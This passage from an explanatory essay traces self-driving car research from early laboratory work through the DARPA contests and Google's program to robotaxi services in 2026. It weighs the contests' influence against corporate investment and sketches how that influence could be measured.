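Self-driving research was well under way before DARPA's first race. In the 1950s General Motors built a concept car that could follow buried cables. In the 1980s and 1990s, the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns developed vision systems that captured the centre of a scene in more detail than its edges, as the human eye does. Carnegie Mellon had the Navlab vehicles, and two Italian universities had a car called ARGO. By 1997 a steering program called RALPH, combined with an early radar, had allowed cars to drive thousands of miles. Carmakers then used parts of this technology in lane-keeping and cruise-control systems without needing a contest.

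These laboratories also trained some of the people whom the contests made famous. Montemerlo completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2003, before the first race, and Thrun had taught there. Eight of the roughly 15 people on Google's team in 2010 had ties to the university, according to the university's institute, which had reason to publicise the number. Still, the count suggests that the contests drew attention to people who were already skilled as much as they developed new talent.

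The best argument for the contests' importance is that they changed what people thought was possible and revived a field that had lost momentum. Urmson reports that much of the work on road vehicles faded after a large American demonstration in 1997, as research money moved to military projects. When DARPA announced its first race, he says, roboticists generally thought it was too hard. Urmson owes much of his career to the contests. Scientific American had no such stake, and its *Robot Race Backgrounder* (2006) reports that the successes of 2005 surprised veteran roboticists who had expected the challenge to go unmet for years.

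#### Money and mileage after 2009

A rival explanation is that companies deserve most of the credit for the progress in self-driving cars. The 2007 contest had a total budget of about $30 million, whereas Ford later committed up to $1 billion to Argo AI alone. The cars that finished the 2007 final drove a combined 330 miles or so in it. Google's cars had driven more than 140,000 miles with only slight human help by October 2010, and 700,000 miles by about 2014.

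These miles mattered because a short course presents few unusual situations and learned software needs examples. The Urban Challenge had shown only that teams could build a car that mostly worked. Urmson told New Equipment Digest that building such a car is comparatively easy and that the real difficulty is making it work all the time.

Larry Burns, who ran research at General Motors during the contests, believes Google's founders brought the industry forward by at least a decade. Carmakers' chief executives had expected the technology to arrive between 2030 and 2040. Burns was a consultant to Waymo when he said this, but General Motors' history supports his view. The company was the lead corporate sponsor of the winning car in 2007 but filed for bankruptcy protection two years later, so it could not follow up the victory as Google did.

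Tether gives the contests primary credit and says that Google provided the money once they had shown that driverless cars were possible. Tether and Burns may both be right, since investors are more likely to fund something that already works in a simple setting. Companies would probably have developed driverless cars without the contests, but Google seems unlikely to have started in 2009 with the same people and as much confidence.

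#### How one could measure the effect

A list of successful founders cannot show what would have happened without a contest. The Urban Challenge offers one possible comparison, because DARPA had planned to take 20 teams to the final and took only 11. Researchers could compare how many papers, patents and companies the finalists and the next nine teams produced over the following decade.

The comparison would be imperfect because the finalists were better to begin with. Adjusting for each team's earlier papers and funding would help, but with so few teams, only a large effect would be detectable. The comparison would also measure the benefit of reaching the final rather than the effect of holding the contest, because both groups had spent more than a year preparing. To estimate the contest's effect, researchers would need to compare self-driving research with a similar field that had no prize,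 before and after 2004.

### Robotaxis in 2026

Waymo has logged 271.3 million driverless miles (437 million km), and Chinese robotaxi services have grown too. *中国自动驾驶驶向“下一站”* (China Automotive News, 2026) reports that Pony.ai had more than 1,700 robotaxis by March. Pony.ai's newest model was earning more than it cost to run in Guangzhou and Shenzhen. WeRide, another operator, averaged more than 21 orders per car per day in China in the second quarter.

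Beijing's test zone in Yizhuang has more than 1,500 vehicles from over 40 companies, including some that do not carry passengers. Together they have driven 65 million km, about a seventh of Waymo's driverless distance, although the Chinese figure may include driving with a safety driver.

The robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox descend directly from DARPA contest teams. Argo AI and Cruise also had contest roots, but Argo AI closed in 2022 and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024. Two other robotaxi companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, are not on Shift Magazine's list. Their engineers may have learned from contest veterans at other companies or from published research, but their growth suggests that by the late 2010s a new company no longer needed a founder who had competed in a DARPA contest.
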